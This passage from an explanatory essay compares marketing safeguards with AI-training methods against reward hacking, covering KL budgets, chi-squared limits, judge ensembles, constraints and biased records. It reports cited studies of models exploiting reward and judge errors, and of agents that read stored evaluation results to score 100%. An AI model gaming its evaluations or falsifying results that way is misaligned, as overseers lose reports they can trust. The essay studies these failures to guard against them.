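In AI training, a KL budget also limits the optimiser without correcting the score it optimises. In *iADD* (2026), a KL penalty made an image generator less likely to exploit errors in its reward, but the generator performed worse than one trained by the researchers' own method without the penalty. *PIRA* (2025) similarly describes limits on divergence as reducing reward hacking but leaving some of the model's potential unused.

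How a model uses its budget also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) describes training in which the developer periodically replaces the starting model in the KL penalty with the current model. In theory, k stages of this have the same result as training once with a penalty k times weaker. The reward model's scores roughly fitted this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements.

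A contact limit protects every customer, whereas a KL budget usually limits only an average, so it can miss drastic changes in a few cases. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites work by Audrey Huang and colleagues showing that another measure, chi-squared divergence, provides guarantees that KL divergence can't. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of new to old probabilities, rather than the logarithm of that ratio as KL divergence does, and subtracts one, so very large increases count for much more.

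| Change in the policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of 10 answers | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Giving a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time | 0.08 | 100 |
| Always encouraging the vulnerable 2% of users, up from 1% of the time | 0.09 | 2.0 |

A chi-squared limit would rule out the second change, which uses very little of a KL budget. But it would still allow the third change before the first, because chi-squared divergence, like KL divergence, is an average over all users.

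Developers can also combine several reward models or judges in an ensemble and use their average score. This works if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab give the formula for judges whose errors are equally large and have an average correlation ρ. A group of J judges is then worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In their tests, four judges were worth only about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1.8.

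They also had judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for a typical single judge. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores clearly beat the simple average. The answers came from a very small model that was right only 3% of the time, so the gain might differ with a better model.

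Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives long answers one point too many, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better. Agreement between the judges therefore doesn't prove that they are right, and a developer needs outside evidence to check them.

The counterpart of secondary metrics in AI training is constrained optimisation, in which the developer maximises the main reward only among policies that meet another requirement, such as a minimum accuracy score. A large gain in approval then can't make up for accuracy below the minimum, as it could if the two were combined in a weighted sum. *Goodhart in the Planner* lists constraints and ensembles among the methods that reduce over-optimisation. But developers usually need a model to measure accuracy too, and training can exploit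 that model's errors.

### What the record leaves out

All of these safeguards except a simple limit depend on a record of results, so they can't detect a harm that nobody chose to record. In the medical training run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three outside judges to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

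On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The same judges gave the verdicts with and without the rubric, so a better judge wouldn't have solved the problem. A developer who had checked the training with an outside panel and the same rubric would have concluded that it was a clear success. However, the verdicts without the rubric are only the opinions of three language models, which may share a dislike of long answers.

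A policy can also change the record of its results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that could read files containing the results of earlier evaluations. In six sets of tests, the runs that exploited these files always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Random assignment doesn't protect against this, because if one version of a model can falsify its results and the other can't, the falsification will look like an improvement.

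The record can become misleading even if every entry is accurate, because a policy affects who remains to be counted. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues give an example with 500 customers who each have a 70% chance of staying another year and 500 who each have a 20% chance. The firm's retention rate rises from 45% to almost 70% within five years because the less loyal customers leave, although no customer has become more loyal. In the same way, a chatbot's average rating can rise because dissatisfied users have stopped using it. A company can avoid this error by comparing everyone it originally assigned to each version of the chatbot, but it then needs a way to learn what happened to the people who left.

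The table compares the five safeguards.

| In marketing | In AI training | Evidence in AI training | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out groups | Judgements kept out of training | Detected a decline that the training score missed | The outside judge shares the error, or nobody records the harm |
| Random variation in who is contacted | Fresh comparisons from the current model | Promising, but with few direct tests | People approve of answers that don't help them |
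| Errors weighted by profit | Weighted criteria and rewards closer to the goal | Mixed | Someone has to choose the weights, and some harms are hard to list |
| Early measures validated on long-run results | Early signs of later benefit to users | Mostly short or simulated tasks | Later benefit is rarely recorded, and training can break the link |
| Contact limits and secondary metrics | KL budgets, ensembles and constraints | Less over-optimisation, sometimes at a cost in performance | Averages hide rare changes, and judges share errors |
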